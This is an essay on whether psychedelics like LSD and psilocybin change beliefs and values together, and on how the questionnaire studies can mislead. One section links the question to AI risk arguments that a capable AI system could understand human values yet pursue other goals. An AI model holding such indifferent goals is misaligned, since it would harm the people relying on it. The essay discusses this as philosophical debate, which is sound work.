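# Psychedelics as drugs that change beliefs and values together

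## Beliefs, values and the drugs that seem to change both

Classic psychedelics, such as LSD and psilocybin (the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms), produce their main effects by activating one type of serotonin receptor in the brain. MDMA, or ecstasy, is not a classic psychedelic because it works mainly by other routes. Classic psychedelics alter perception, emotion and the sense of self for some hours. Some people who take them also report much longer-lasting changes in what they believe, for example about whether consciousness is purely physical, and in what they care about, such as nature, religion, other people or money. When both change in the same person after the same dose, the case is relevant to an old question in the philosophy of mind about how far what someone knows and what they care about can vary independently. That question now also matters in debates about the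 risks of artificial intelligence.

Albert Hofmann, the Swiss chemist who first made LSD, gave an early report of beliefs and values changing together in *LSD My Problem Child* (1980). He recalled a lunch with a young industrialist from Toronto who wanted to thank him. The man had been "100 percent a businessman, with a purely materialistic world view", and LSD had opened his eyes to the spiritual side of life. He had become receptive to philosophy and the arts, and religion and metaphysics now mattered a great deal to him. He hoped his wife would change in a similar way.

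Kähönen's *Psychedelic unselfing* (2023) quotes this passage as prima facie evidence that psychedelics sometimes change a person's values radically. The evidence is thin, because Hofmann heard about the man's earlier life only in retrospect and describes no check on whether the man now lived differently. "Materialistic" is also ambiguous in Hofmann's sentence. It could mean the belief that everything is physical or a preoccupation with money and possessions, which is a value.

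Hofmann's visitors were also a selected group. He wrote that people harmed by LSD usually ended up in hospital or at the police station rather than in his office. He did meet one such person, an American teacher named Joan, who told him that she was an angel and had to rescue her country by getting President Johnson to take LSD. Some months later she was in a psychiatric hospital in Israel. Hofmann presents her as an example of the drug's tragic effects, though we can't tell from his account whether she would have become ill anyway. If LSD was responsible, it changed both her beliefs about herself and her purpose for the worse.

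### What the drugs do

There is direct evidence that LSD's effects depend on the serotonin 2A receptor. Holze, Vizeli and colleagues (2020), in *Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide*, gave 16 healthy volunteers a placebo and four doses of LSD, from 25 to 200 micrograms, on separate days. On another day, the volunteers took ketanserin, which blocks the receptor, an hour before the 200-microgram dose. That dose then felt roughly like 25 micrograms. Without ketanserin, pleasant effects levelled off at 100 micrograms, but ego dissolution, a temporary loss of the sense of being a self distinct from the world, was greater at 200 micrograms than at 100. Only the 200-microgram dose caused significant anxiety.

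Current clinical trials use doses from the upper part of this range or its equivalent. Two phase 3 trials of psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression used a full dose of 25 mg, according to Derman (2026) in *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. Definium Therapeutics (2026), which is developing LSD as a treatment for anxiety, gave its phase 3 participants a single dose of 100 micrograms.

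LSD and psilocybin differ mainly in how long they last. Holze, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *Direct comparison of the acute effects of lysergic acid diethylamide and psilocybin*, gave both drugs to the same 28 volunteers. The effects of 30 mg of psilocybin lasted 6.5 hours on average, compared with 9.3 hours for 100 micrograms of LSD and 11 hours for 200 micrograms. The volunteers' ratings of these three doses were otherwise very similar, while 15 mg of psilocybin was clearly weaker. This similarity gives some reason to consider studies of the two drugs together, at least when the doses are comparable.

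At higher doses, people may describe "melting" into their surroundings or a sense of unity with other people or with nature. According to the narrative review *Psychedelics as a Therapeutic Opportunity or Threat* (2025), people in this state often have some features of what researchers call a mystical-type experience. They may feel that they have left time and space behind and that everything is in harmony, and they may be convinced that they have learned something fundamental about life. Someone who leaves the session with that conviction has, from their point of view, a reason to revise their beliefs, whether or not the insight is true.

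Similar experiences occur without any drug. Another of Hofmann's visitors, a hospital secretary, read a description of an LSD session and recognised an experience she had had at sunrise on a mountain when she was young. She had spent years fearing the state and looking for it again, through several changes of job and relationship. If her case is typical, some of the lasting effects may depend on the experience itself, however it comes about.

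The result also depends on what researchers call "set" (the person's mood, history and expectations) and "setting" (the place and the company). Kähönen considers both pivotal and holds that only some psychedelic experiences change values. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) questioned people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies and found an average shift away from materialist views of mind and reality. Feeling emotionally in step with the group predicted the shift, and the strength of that link depended on how prone participants were to conform to their peers. The researchers also note that psychedelics temporarily make people more suggestible. Participants could therefore adopt the worldview of a ceremony leader or companion more easily than usual, and part of the drug's apparent effect on belief may come from the company.

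### Belief, value and direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by their direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could end up identical, but they differ in what should change when a list doesn't match the basket. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket.

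A belief is like the detective's record: it should match the world, and it is mistaken if the world is otherwise. A value is like the shopping list. It moves a person to make the world match it, and a gap between the two is no error in the value. Someone who values clean rivers has not made a mistake when the local river turns out to be filthy. (The philosophical literature mostly discusses desires. Values are steadier and more general than most desires but have the same direction.)

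Turning the metaphor into a strict definition has proved hard. Michael Smith tried to do it by describing how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, a belief that *p* (for example, that the road is dry) tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content *not-p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive the perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) offers counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing.

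Smith could reply that only perceptions the person accepts as evidence should count. But accepting something as evidence already involves believing something, so the definition of belief would be circular. Sobel and Copp raise the same difficulty for definitions based on how beliefs and desires ought to behave. They do not dispute that the two states are subject to different norms, but they object to the idea that this difference explains what the states are. Their objection matters little here because the distinction is only needed to sort reported changes into two groups.

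Kähönen notes that psychologists commonly define values as abstract beliefs or cognitive structures that govern priorities and guide choices. On that definition, every change of value is a change of belief, so the question of whether one can change without the other hardly arises. Here, a value is something that a person treats as important and is moved to pursue or protect. If the Toronto businessman had come to believe that art matters but never spent any time on it, he would have acquired an opinion about value without changing his values.

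Some philosophers reject the sharp division. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes philosophers who believe in "besires", single states with both directions of fit. Their favourite examples are moral beliefs. On this view, seeing that an act is cruel means already having some motive against it. The insights people report from psychedelics can also look like besires. "Everything is connected" sounds like a statement of fact, but people who say it after a session often seem to mean that they now care about more things.

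### Three versions of separability

The claim that knowing and caring are separable can mean at least three things, and evidence for or against one may not apply to the others.

*Conceptual* separability is the claim that beliefs and values are different kinds of state, so an agent with any combination of information and aims can be described without contradiction. Direction of fit supports this claim, and besires count against it. Experiments provide little evidence either way.

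Beliefs and values are *functionally* separable in a particular system if some change to that system would alter one and leave the other as it was. Whether they are separable is an empirical question and a matter of degree. It also depends on the means of intervention, since a teacher, a surgeon and a drug can each bring about changes that the others cannot. Separability may also hold in only one direction. A person might gain knowledge without any change in their values, even if nothing could change their values without also changing their beliefs.

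*Architectural* separability is the claim that the system stores beliefs and values in different parts. In an old-fashioned chess program, for example, one piece of code sets out the rules and searches through possible moves, and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score, the program would play to lose, but the code for the rules would stay the same.

Storing beliefs and values separately makes it easy to change one without the other, but this can also happen without separate stores. For example, a toy system might have two adjustable quantities, *x* and *y*, with the strength of a belief given by *b* = *x* + *y* and the strength of a value by *v* = *x* − *y*. Raising *x* alone strengthens both, while raising *x* and *y* by the same amount strengthens only the belief. The belief and the value are therefore functionally separable, even though neither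 *x* nor *y* is a store of beliefs or a store of values. If the value were instead *v* = 2*b*, any change to one would change the other.

*Direction of Fit*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the more physical example of a robot that shakes hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and a single parameter sets how much it revises that expectation as the other person's hand moves. When the parameter is high, the robot adjusts fully to the other hand, and its grip is passive and weak. When the parameter is low, the expectation stays fixed and the robot forces the handshake to match it. The same stored expectation acts as a belief at the high setting and as a desire at the low one, so beliefs and desires can have different roles without being stored in different places.

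### Why the question arises for AI

One family of arguments about AI risk depends on beliefs and values being separable. These arguments hold that a very capable system could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else, an idea summarized in the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care." *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is often read as predicting that machines would fail to understand human values. In a note added to the essay, Yudkowsky denies having argued this. He writes that the complexity of human values matters because it bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

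Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, paraphrases the quarrel that followed. Critics observe that language models picked up common sense rather easily and mostly do what their users intend, and they think MIRI should have revised its views. MIRI's side replies that the argument was always about whether AI would care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of those values is no reason to think it shares them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a little caring would not be enough. They reason that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so people will flourish in future only if superintelligences care specifically about people flourishing.

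The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes an intermediate position. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he grants that a system can know what honesty or helpfulness means without being motivated by it. But he also gives a reason to be unsure about one premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which is that current models begin their training on a vast body of human writing and so need such concepts very early.

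Other critics object to the kind of machine the slogan suggests. A genie that knows and does not care sounds like the chess program, which keeps its goals separate from its information. Developers do not build language models that way. Training adjusts one large set of numerical weights, and both what the model knows and what it tends to pursue depend on those weights. If the risk argument needs a separate goal module, it may not apply to such systems.

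Defenders of the argument can answer that the human brain also has no obvious component that stores goals separately from information, yet people can understand what others want without caring about it. A competent fraudster, for example, understands very well what his victims hope for and uses that understanding against them.

Psychedelics complicate this answer, because they seem to show the same integrated system changing its picture of the world and its concerns together. Hofmann himself thought the two were bound up with each other. He blamed the destruction of the environment on a conception of reality that sets the self against the world, and wrote that such a misuse of knowledge could not have come from people who experienced themselves as part of living nature. On this view, anyone who saw reality rightly would care rightly as well. A critic of separability could build the following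 argument on the drug studies:

1. A single dose of a classic psychedelic can produce lasting changes in both beliefs and values in the same person.
2. The two changes have a common cause in the brain; they are not an artefact of measurement or two unrelated effects of the same drug.
3. The brain is an integrated system.
4. If one intervention on an integrated system changes beliefs and values through a common cause, then in systems of that kind knowing cannot change while caring stays fixed.
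5. Trained neural networks are integrated systems of the same kind.
6. Therefore, in a trained neural network, knowing and caring are not functionally separable, and a network that comes to understand human values will to some extent come to care about them.

Trials and surveys can test the first two premises, which are claims about drugs and people. The third is open to dispute because some brain circuits are specialised for reward, and "integrated" may be a matter of degree. The fourth moves from what happened after a dose to the claim that it could not happen otherwise, and the fifth extends the result from brains to machines. The conclusion also depends on what kind of beliefs change. Materialism and the unity of all things are theories about reality, and a person may change their mind about either without learning anything about what other people want.

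## What the questionnaires measure and how the studies can mislead

Almost all the evidence that psychedelics change beliefs and values comes from questionnaires. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement or how important something is to them, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. The score's name can be misleading, because some scales labelled "values" contain statements of belief and others mix the two.

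One way to sort the statements is to imagine how two people would answer them. A statement is at least partly about value if two people who agree about the facts but care about different things would answer it differently. It is at least partly about belief if two people who care about the same things but disagree about the facts would answer it differently. A statement can pass both tests, which makes it mixed, or neither.

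Even a statement purely about values is only indirect evidence of what a person cares about. Someone who rates the importance of family at 9 out of 10 is reporting a belief about themselves, and that belief could be wrong.

### Scales that are mostly about belief or mostly about value

The Metaphysical Beliefs Questionnaire comes closest to measuring belief alone. Timmermann and colleagues built it from three statements in earlier research and ten of their own. One statement is that the mind has an entirely material explanation. Another is that mind, consciousness or soul is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe, a view known as panpsychism. Answers to nine of the 13 statements were correlated, and the researchers combined these into a score for "non-physicalist beliefs". The score measures how far someone is from physicalism, but not which alternative they prefer. A person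 who thinks mind and matter are separate and a person who thinks the physical world is an illusion can both score highly.

One of the nine statements, that other realms of existence are "more important than everyday reality", combines a belief with a value, because a person could believe in such realms but care more about everyday life. Timmermann and colleagues left this statement out of the five-item version they used in a clinical trial, so the trial score covers only beliefs. They based their own ten statements partly on interviews with people who had taken DMT or psilocybin. This helps the questionnaire detect the changes that users typically describe, but participants who have read such accounts may also recognise which answers fit a profound experience.

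The Valued Living Questionnaire mostly measures values. People rate the importance of ten areas of life, including family, friendship, work, education, recreation, spirituality, community life and physical self-care, from 1 to 10. *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA* (Calder, Diehl and colleagues, 2026) added environmental issues and art, two items that nobody has yet validated. Spirituality is the hardest of the twelve to classify as a belief or a value. A person might rate it higher because they now believe that a spiritual reality exists, or because they care more about a practice they already had.

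The psychologist Shalom Schwartz classifies values more systematically. He distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (care for all people and for nature) make up "self-transcendence", which lies opposite "self-enhancement", made up of achievement and power. One of his questionnaires uses items that count as value items by the test above. People read short descriptions of someone's goals, such as being rich or helping others, and rate how much that person is like them.

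Schwartz also recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value, because he is interested in priorities. If someone leaves a psychedelic session feeling that everything matters more, all their ratings may rise by a point, and the subtraction removes that rise. Calder and colleagues analysed the ratings without such a correction. However, only some of their twelve values rose, which is evidence against a general rise being the whole explanation.

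The Life Changes Inventory has 50 items, each rated from −2 ("strongly decreased") to +2 ("strongly increased"). According to *The Life Changes Inventory Revised*, people used Dr. Ring's original to rate how their values had changed after a near-death experience. Some of the nine subscales, such as concern for others and concern with worldly achievement, measure values. Self-acceptance is an attitude to oneself and doesn't fit well as either a value or a belief. Spirituality and religiousness probably mix the two, since a person can become more religious by coming to believe in God or by caring more about worship. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) call the inventory a measure of values in some places and of "values and beliefs" in others.

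### Scales that mix the two

The full Nature Relatedness Scale has 21 items, of which eight concern identity, six concern contact with nature, and seven concern a person's "perspective" on conservation. *Is Nature Relatedness Associated with Better Mental and Physical Health?* gives two examples of perspective items. Agreeing with either lowers the score. One is that conservation is unnecessary because nature can recover from any human impact, which is largely a belief about ecosystems. The other is that humans have a right to use natural resources however they like, which is a moral view. In that study, someone's answer to one perspective item was also a poor guide to their answers to the others. The perspective items had an internal consistency of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.85 for the identity items.

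Psychedelic researchers often use a six-item version, the NR-6. Nisbet and Zelenski (2013), in *The NR-6*, chose the items largely on statistical grounds, using data from more than 1,200 people, and ended up with none from the perspective group. They reasoned that those items may measure environmental attitudes, which are related to a sense of connection but distinct from it. Among the six items, preferring a remote wilderness for a holiday is a taste, noticing wildlife is a habit of attention, and regarding nature as an important part of who you are is close to a value. The hardest item to classify is "I feel very connected to all living things and the earth", which could express affection, a belief that all life is one, or just a feeling. A rise in NR-6 scores is therefore some evidence that people care more about nature, but almost no evidence about whether their factual beliefs about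 nature have changed.

The usual measure of authoritarian attitudes consists of five statements. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) prints them in full. Three are mostly about values: that schools should teach obedience to authority, that people should obey even a law that is wrong, and that public protest meetings against the government should not be allowed. Agreement with the fourth, that lawbreakers deserve stiffer sentences, can also depend on factual beliefs. Two people who both want less crime may disagree about it because only one of them thinks that long sentences deter criminals. The fifth, that young people "don't have enough respect for traditional values", combines a claim about young people with a judgement about how much respect is enough. Agreement counts as authoritarian on all five, so someone who became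 less inclined to agree with any strong statement would seem to have become less authoritarian.

The NEO inventory measures five broad personality traits, including openness to experience. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths used the full 240-item version in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*. Its 48 openness items are divided into six facets: fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, ideas, actions and values. Having an active imagination is neither a belief about the world nor a value, while enjoying abstract ideas is a taste and so closer to a value.

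A higher score on the facet called "values" suggests that someone holds inherited moral rules less firmly, but the facet doesn't measure how much they value anything in particular. Charney's *Liberal bias and the five-factor model* lists four of its eight items. People score higher if they agree that laws should change with the needs of a changing world, or that other societies' ideas of right and wrong may be right for those societies. They score lower if they agree that we should look to religious authorities on moral issues, or that "the new morality of permissiveness is no morality at all". Charney objects that these items build liberal opinions into the definition of an open mind. The items also mix beliefs with values. Two people may care equally about acting rightly but disagree about whether a priest is well placed to know what is right. Charney notes that the item about other societies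 can be read as moral relativism, which is a theory about morality. A higher score for Openness as a whole is even weaker evidence about values, since 40 of its 48 items belong to other facets.

### When only the belief items move

A hypothetical four-item scale called "environmental values" has answers from 1 to 5. Two items are about facts ("Human activity does lasting damage to nature" and "Most animals can suffer"), and two are about priorities ("Protecting wild animals matters to me" and "I would accept a lower income to save a forest"). Three people answer 3 to every item before taking a drug and give the following answers afterwards.

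| Participant | Each belief item | Each value item | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Ben | 3 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| Carla | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 3.0 → 4.0 |

The average score has risen by 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, that is an effect size of 0.5, which researchers would normally call medium. They might then report that the drug strengthened environmental values, even though nobody's answers to the value items changed.

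This mistake is worse when researchers are looking for joint changes. Suppose the same three people also complete a separate questionnaire about factual beliefs, and their scores rise by 0, 1 and 2 points. These changes correlate perfectly with the changes on the "values" scale (0, 0.5 and 1), because both scales reflect the same change in belief. A mixed scale can also hide real changes. If Carla's scores had risen by a point on the belief items and fallen by a point on the value items, her average would have stayed at 3. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by analysing the belief and value items separately, as long as they have enough of each.

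### Asking about change and measuring it twice

Researchers can find out whether someone's values have changed in two ways. They can ask the same questions before and after the drug and subtract the scores, as Calder and colleagues did with the Valued Living Questionnaire, or they can ask people afterwards how much they have changed. The Life Changes Inventory is a questionnaire of the second kind. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues gave it 8 and 85 days after the dose and had no score from before the dose to compare it with.

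Asking people after a session whether they have changed tends to inflate the change they report. To say whether their concern for others has increased, they need to know how concerned they were before, which few will remember clearly. It is easier to infer that they must have changed because the session felt profound. They may also credit the drug with changes that were already under way. Researchers sometimes add to the problem by comparing the answers with zero. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, for example, tested participants' ratings of how their attitudes, mood and behaviour had changed against an assumed rating of "no change".

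The two methods can give different answers about the same people. MacLean and colleagues describe a controlled study from 1967 in which healthy volunteers claimed lasting changes after LSD, but a large set of personality, creativity and aesthetic tests showed no significant change six months later. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found a similar mismatch with psilocybin. Participants who took it reported more change on the Life Changes Inventory than those who took a placebo, but the two groups' personality scores, measured before and after, did not differ. This alone proves little, because personality is different from values. But the researchers also gave before-and-after questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility, which overlap with the inventory's "concern for others", and found no difference between the groups on those either.

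Measuring people before and after an experience can miss a change, because the experience can alter how they use the scale. Suppose someone rates their spirituality at 7 and then has an experience that makes their earlier spirituality seem shallow. They may answer 7 again, even though they now think the first answer should have been 3 and would sincerely report a large change. A null result from repeated measurement therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened, but false changes are harder to produce this way.

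### Unblinding and expectancy

Participants in a blinded trial are not supposed to know which treatment they received, but the effects of a full dose of psilocybin are so obvious that this is very difficult to achieve. The problem is called functional unblinding, and Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think it very likely occurred in their trial, which used starch as the placebo. They suggest that another psychoactive drug or a very low dose of psilocybin would have been a better comparison.

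In one of the two studies that MacLean and colleagues combined, the comparison drug was the stimulant methylphenidate. In one of the studies that Simonsson and colleagues report, healthy volunteers knew they would get psilocybin in both sessions but not that the first dose would be only 1 mg, too little for a psychedelic experience. Such designs make people's expectations more equal before a session, but an hour or two later participants can still tell whether they are feeling strong effects or none.

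Unblinding matters because people have expectations about what psychedelics do. *Do psychedelics change beliefs?* (2022) concludes that these expectations might influence both the immediate experience and the longer-term changes. Someone who expects to become more spiritual may notice and report every sign of it, while someone who realises they got the placebo may report less change than they otherwise would. Both responses widen the gap between the groups. To try to limit the problem, Calder and colleagues didn't tell participants that the survey was about values and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). They also found that attitudes to psychedelics did not predict who changed, but this was a weak test because almost everyone in the sample was favourable.

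Expectancy is the most serious threat to claims about joint change, because it can affect every scale at once. Suppose a participant's reported change in belief is *B* + *g* and their reported change in value is *V* + *g*. *B* and *V* are the real changes, and *g* is what a wish to report personal growth adds to both. If *g* is unrelated to the real changes, then

Cov(*B* + *g*, *V* + *g*) = Cov(*B*, *V*) + Var(*g*).

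The covariance on the left measures how much the two reported changes vary together. Even if the real changes are unrelated (Cov(*B*, *V*) = 0), the reported ones will be correlated if some participants are keener to report growth than others. If *B*, *V* and *g* also have the same variance, the correlation will then be 0.5. Measuring people twice does not remove this problem, since the wish to report growth can affect their second set of answers.

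Ratings from friends or relatives are a partial check on self-reports, because they don't depend on the participant's wish to have grown. *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca* used both kinds of rating, before the ceremonies and three months later. But friends who know about the ceremony may have expectations too, and they can judge someone's kindness more easily than that person's view of consciousness.

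### Who takes part and who stays

People who volunteer for psychedelic studies are unusual, and this can bias the results in either direction. Many already hold the views that the drugs are supposed to produce, which leaves less room for change. Before they took anything, the participants in *From Egoism to Ecoism* scored 13 to 20 percent higher on nature relatedness than comparable populations. MacLean and colleagues' volunteers had average Openness scores of about 63 and 65, against a norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and 90 percent of them regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. But people looking for a new outlook may also be more ready to adopt one than the general population. Some may already be changing, and without a control group, that change would look like an effect of the drug. If they were already rethinking both their worldview and their priorities,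 the drug would seem to have changed both together.

Many participants also drop out before the end. In the largest study that Simonsson and colleagues report, 629 people completed the first survey, but only 269 answered after two weeks and 180 after four. Timmermann and colleagues had 866 respondents, but their before-and-after comparisons include only 122 of them. Dropout exaggerates change if people who had a powerful experience are more willing to keep filling in forms. For example, suppose 40 people out of 100 change by one point and the other 60 don't. The true average change is 0.4 points. If 32 of the people who changed and 24 of the others return, the average among those who remain is 32/56, or about 0.57. Dropout would instead understate change if people who felt transformed lost interest in surveys.

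Researchers often check whether the people who dropped out of a study resembled those who stayed. Calder and colleagues found no significant differences in demographics, drugs taken or starting scores. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody measured how much the people who left had changed. If people return because they feel transformed, the average changes in beliefs and values will both be too high, which can make the group seem to have changed in both when it did not.

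### Where the scores start

Any single score depends partly on chance, such as the person's mood that day. People who score unusually low once tend to score higher the next time, whether or not they take a drug, an effect called regression to the mean. Calder and colleagues found that, for all twelve values, people who gave an area of life a lower rating at the start were more likely to rate it higher a week later. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern. It would not by itself raise a group's average, because people who started unusually high would fall back. The average does move when people enter a study at an unusual time in their lives, such as when they turn to psychedelics because they feel bad or join a trial because they are depressed.

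A low mood could reduce both a person's interest in other people and their sense that the universe has any meaning. If the mood lifts on its own, both scores rise, and this regression to the mean can be mistaken for a joint effect of the drug. Patients randomly assigned to a control group would show the same recovery, so researchers could subtract it. *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018) compared seven depressed patients with seven healthy people who received no treatment. That comparison shows whether scores drift when people answer the same questions again, but not how far the patients' scores would have moved without psilocybin.

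Floor effects, by contrast, hide change. The lowest possible score on the authoritarianism scale is 1, and the average starting scores in Simonsson and colleagues' three studies were between 1.87 and 2.24, compared with 2.89 among Lyons and Carhart-Harris's patients. Someone who already rejects all five statements as strongly as the scale allows can't score lower after a dose. Ceiling effects are the same problem at the top of a scale, for example when a person has already rated family at 10. Both can make beliefs and values seem to change separately when they changed together. If a drug changed someone's view of consciousness and made them less authoritarian, but they already scored 1 for authoritarianism, only their belief score could change.

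## Changes in beliefs about consciousness and reality

Most researchers who study psychedelics and belief have asked either whether people still think that everything is physical (physicalism) or which things they think are conscious. Both kinds of belief have shifted in some studies, but the shifts are small when researchers measure people before and after the drug, and one large survey found no overall move away from physicalism.

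### The shift away from physicalism

Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people a week before a psychedelic ceremony, retreat or other guided session, and again four weeks and six months after it. They compared the scores of 122 of their 866 respondents, who had on average moved away from physicalism by *d* = 0.33 at four weeks and *d* = 0.46 at six months.

These effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so they mainly reflect how consistently people moved. If the changes were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.33 would mean that about 63 percent of people moved away from physicalism and 37 percent towards it. The shift looks smaller relative to the differences between people. Starting beliefs predicted beliefs at four weeks with a standardised coefficient of 0.75. If the correlation *r* between the two sets of scores was about the same, the standard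 deviation of the changes was √(2(1 − *r*)), or about 0.71, times that of the scores. The four-week shift was then about 0.23 standard deviations of the scores.

The shift was larger among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, with *d* = 0.53 at four weeks and 0.73 at six months. Experienced users may have shifted less because earlier psychedelic use had already changed their beliefs. At the start of the study, people who had used psychedelics more often were somewhat less physicalist (*r* = 0.22), though this could also be because people who doubt physicalism are keener on psychedelics. First-time users may also have expected more from the session.

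Fatalism, the belief that what will happen is already fixed, had risen by *d* = 0.25 at four weeks, but the rise remained significant at six months only among first-time users. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture reinforces non-physicalist ideas more than fatalistic ones. If so, part of the six-month shift away from physicalism came from what people read and whom they talked to after the session. This might also explain why that shift was, if anything, larger at six months than at four weeks.

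The researchers also grouped people by whether they agreed most strongly with materialism, dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate) or idealism (the view that everything derives from mind). More than half of the materialists later left their group, mostly for dualism or no clear preference. But 37 percent of the strong dualists also ended up with no clear preference. Regression to the mean would produce some movement of this kind. Only the materialists left at a statistically significant rate.

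The survey had no control group, so Timmermann and colleagues also used data from a clinical trial with 59 depressed patients. Thirty patients received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin and a daily placebo. The other 29 received two 1 mg doses of psilocybin and daily escitalopram, a common antidepressant. After six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism by *d* = 0.45. The escitalopram group's shift in the same direction (*d* = 0.2) was not significant.

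To show that two treatments differ, researchers need to compare the changes in the two groups directly. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other is not enough. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, write that the trial report contains no such comparison. Timmermann and colleagues do report an interaction between drug and time (*p* = 0.041), but this is a one-tailed value, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They justified the one-tailed test by saying that the survey results had given them a clear prediction. The usual two-tailed value would be about 0.08.

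The trial still provides better evidence than the survey does that psilocybin itself contributes to the shift, because the researchers assigned the treatments at random. But it doesn't rule out expectancy as a cause, and patients may also have picked up non-physicalist ideas from the staff, whose views nobody recorded.

### Who changes their mind

Timmermann and colleagues found the relationship between feeling in step with the group, peer conformity and belief change using a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. In the same model, people were more likely to feel in step with others during the session if they were younger, female or prone to becoming absorbed in experiences, or if they had felt "at one" with the group a few hours beforehand.

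This pattern fits the idea that people adopt the worldview of those around them but can't establish it. The analysis was exploratory, and some people may have felt more in step with the group because they were already coming to accept its ideas. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to know what the other participants and the organisers believed, and see whether newcomers moved towards those beliefs.

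The researchers had also expected people with stronger mystical-type experiences to change their beliefs more, but they found no significant effect and dropped the variable from the model. Nayak and colleagues, who studied people taking psilocybin outside the laboratory, found that mystical experience scores did not predict changes on any of their 15 belief measures. These results are some evidence against the simplest explanation of belief change, that someone has an apparent revelation and believes it, because a stronger revelation should then usually produce a larger change. One possible defence is that the questionnaire measures how intense an experience was but captures little about which theory of reality it seemed to support.

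### Which things are conscious

Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, report much larger changes in what people regard as conscious. They surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. Each person recalled the experience that had changed their beliefs most, which was eight years earlier on average, and rated their beliefs before it, after it, and at the time of the survey.

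Nayak and colleagues later asked 255 people to rate the same statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) before and after they took psilocybin. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Is it conscious, or capable of conscious experience? | Agreement as remembered years later: before → after | Average rating at the time: before → 2–3 months after |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 80% → 97% | 2.62 → 2.71 |
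| Other people | 78% → 94% | 2.61 → 2.70 |
| Non-human primates | 63% → 83% | 2.10 → 2.33 |
| Four-legged animals | 59% → 79% | 1.91 → 2.11 |
| Insects | 33% → 57% | 0.85 → 1.38 |
| Fungi | 21% → 56% | 0.67 → 1.11 |
| Plants | 26% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.95 |
| Natural objects, such as rocks | 8% → 26% | −1.19 → −0.90 |
| Man-made objects, such as chairs | 3% → 15% | −1.63 → −1.43 |
| The universe | 34% → 80% | 1.40 → 1.60 |

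The first row gives a reason to distrust the remembered figures. A fifth of respondents to the retrospective survey indicated that, before the drug, they had not agreed that they were capable of conscious experience. It is unlikely that so many people really doubted this. In the later study, people gave the statement an average of 2.62 out of 3 before they took anything. The retrospective respondents may have exaggerated how much they had changed, or they may have come to mean something grander by "conscious experience". Either way, agreement rose by 17 percentage points on a statement that almost everyone should have agreed with already. The rises for plants (35 points) and the universe (46 points) are larger, so this kind of error may explain only part of them.

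Nayak and colleagues noticed the same problem more generally. People in the retrospective survey remembered lower "before" ratings than participants in the later study gave before their session, while the "after" ratings in the two studies were similar. Recall bias would explain the gap in "before" ratings, but so would a difference between the samples. The retrospective survey recruited people whose beliefs had changed, and they may really have started from lower ratings. Most participants in the later study had taken psychedelics before, so their beliefs might already have changed.

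The ratings still rose in the prospective study, with the largest increase for insects (0.35 standard deviations after two to three months). The study's advertisements didn't mention beliefs, which reduces the risk that it attracted people hoping to change theirs. But it had no control group, so people may have answered differently a few months later just because being asked whether ants are conscious made them think about the question. This wouldn't easily explain why the ratings tended to rise more among first-time users, though that comparison was exploratory.

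### What did not move

Nayak and colleagues also asked 623 people how much they agreed with single statements of materialism, idealism and dualism. Agreement did not change significantly for any of the three. Average agreement with materialism, for example, was −1.07 before psilocybin and −1.05 two to three months later. The only significant change among the metaphysical statements was a small rise in agreement with determinism, the view that everything that has happened had to happen as it did.

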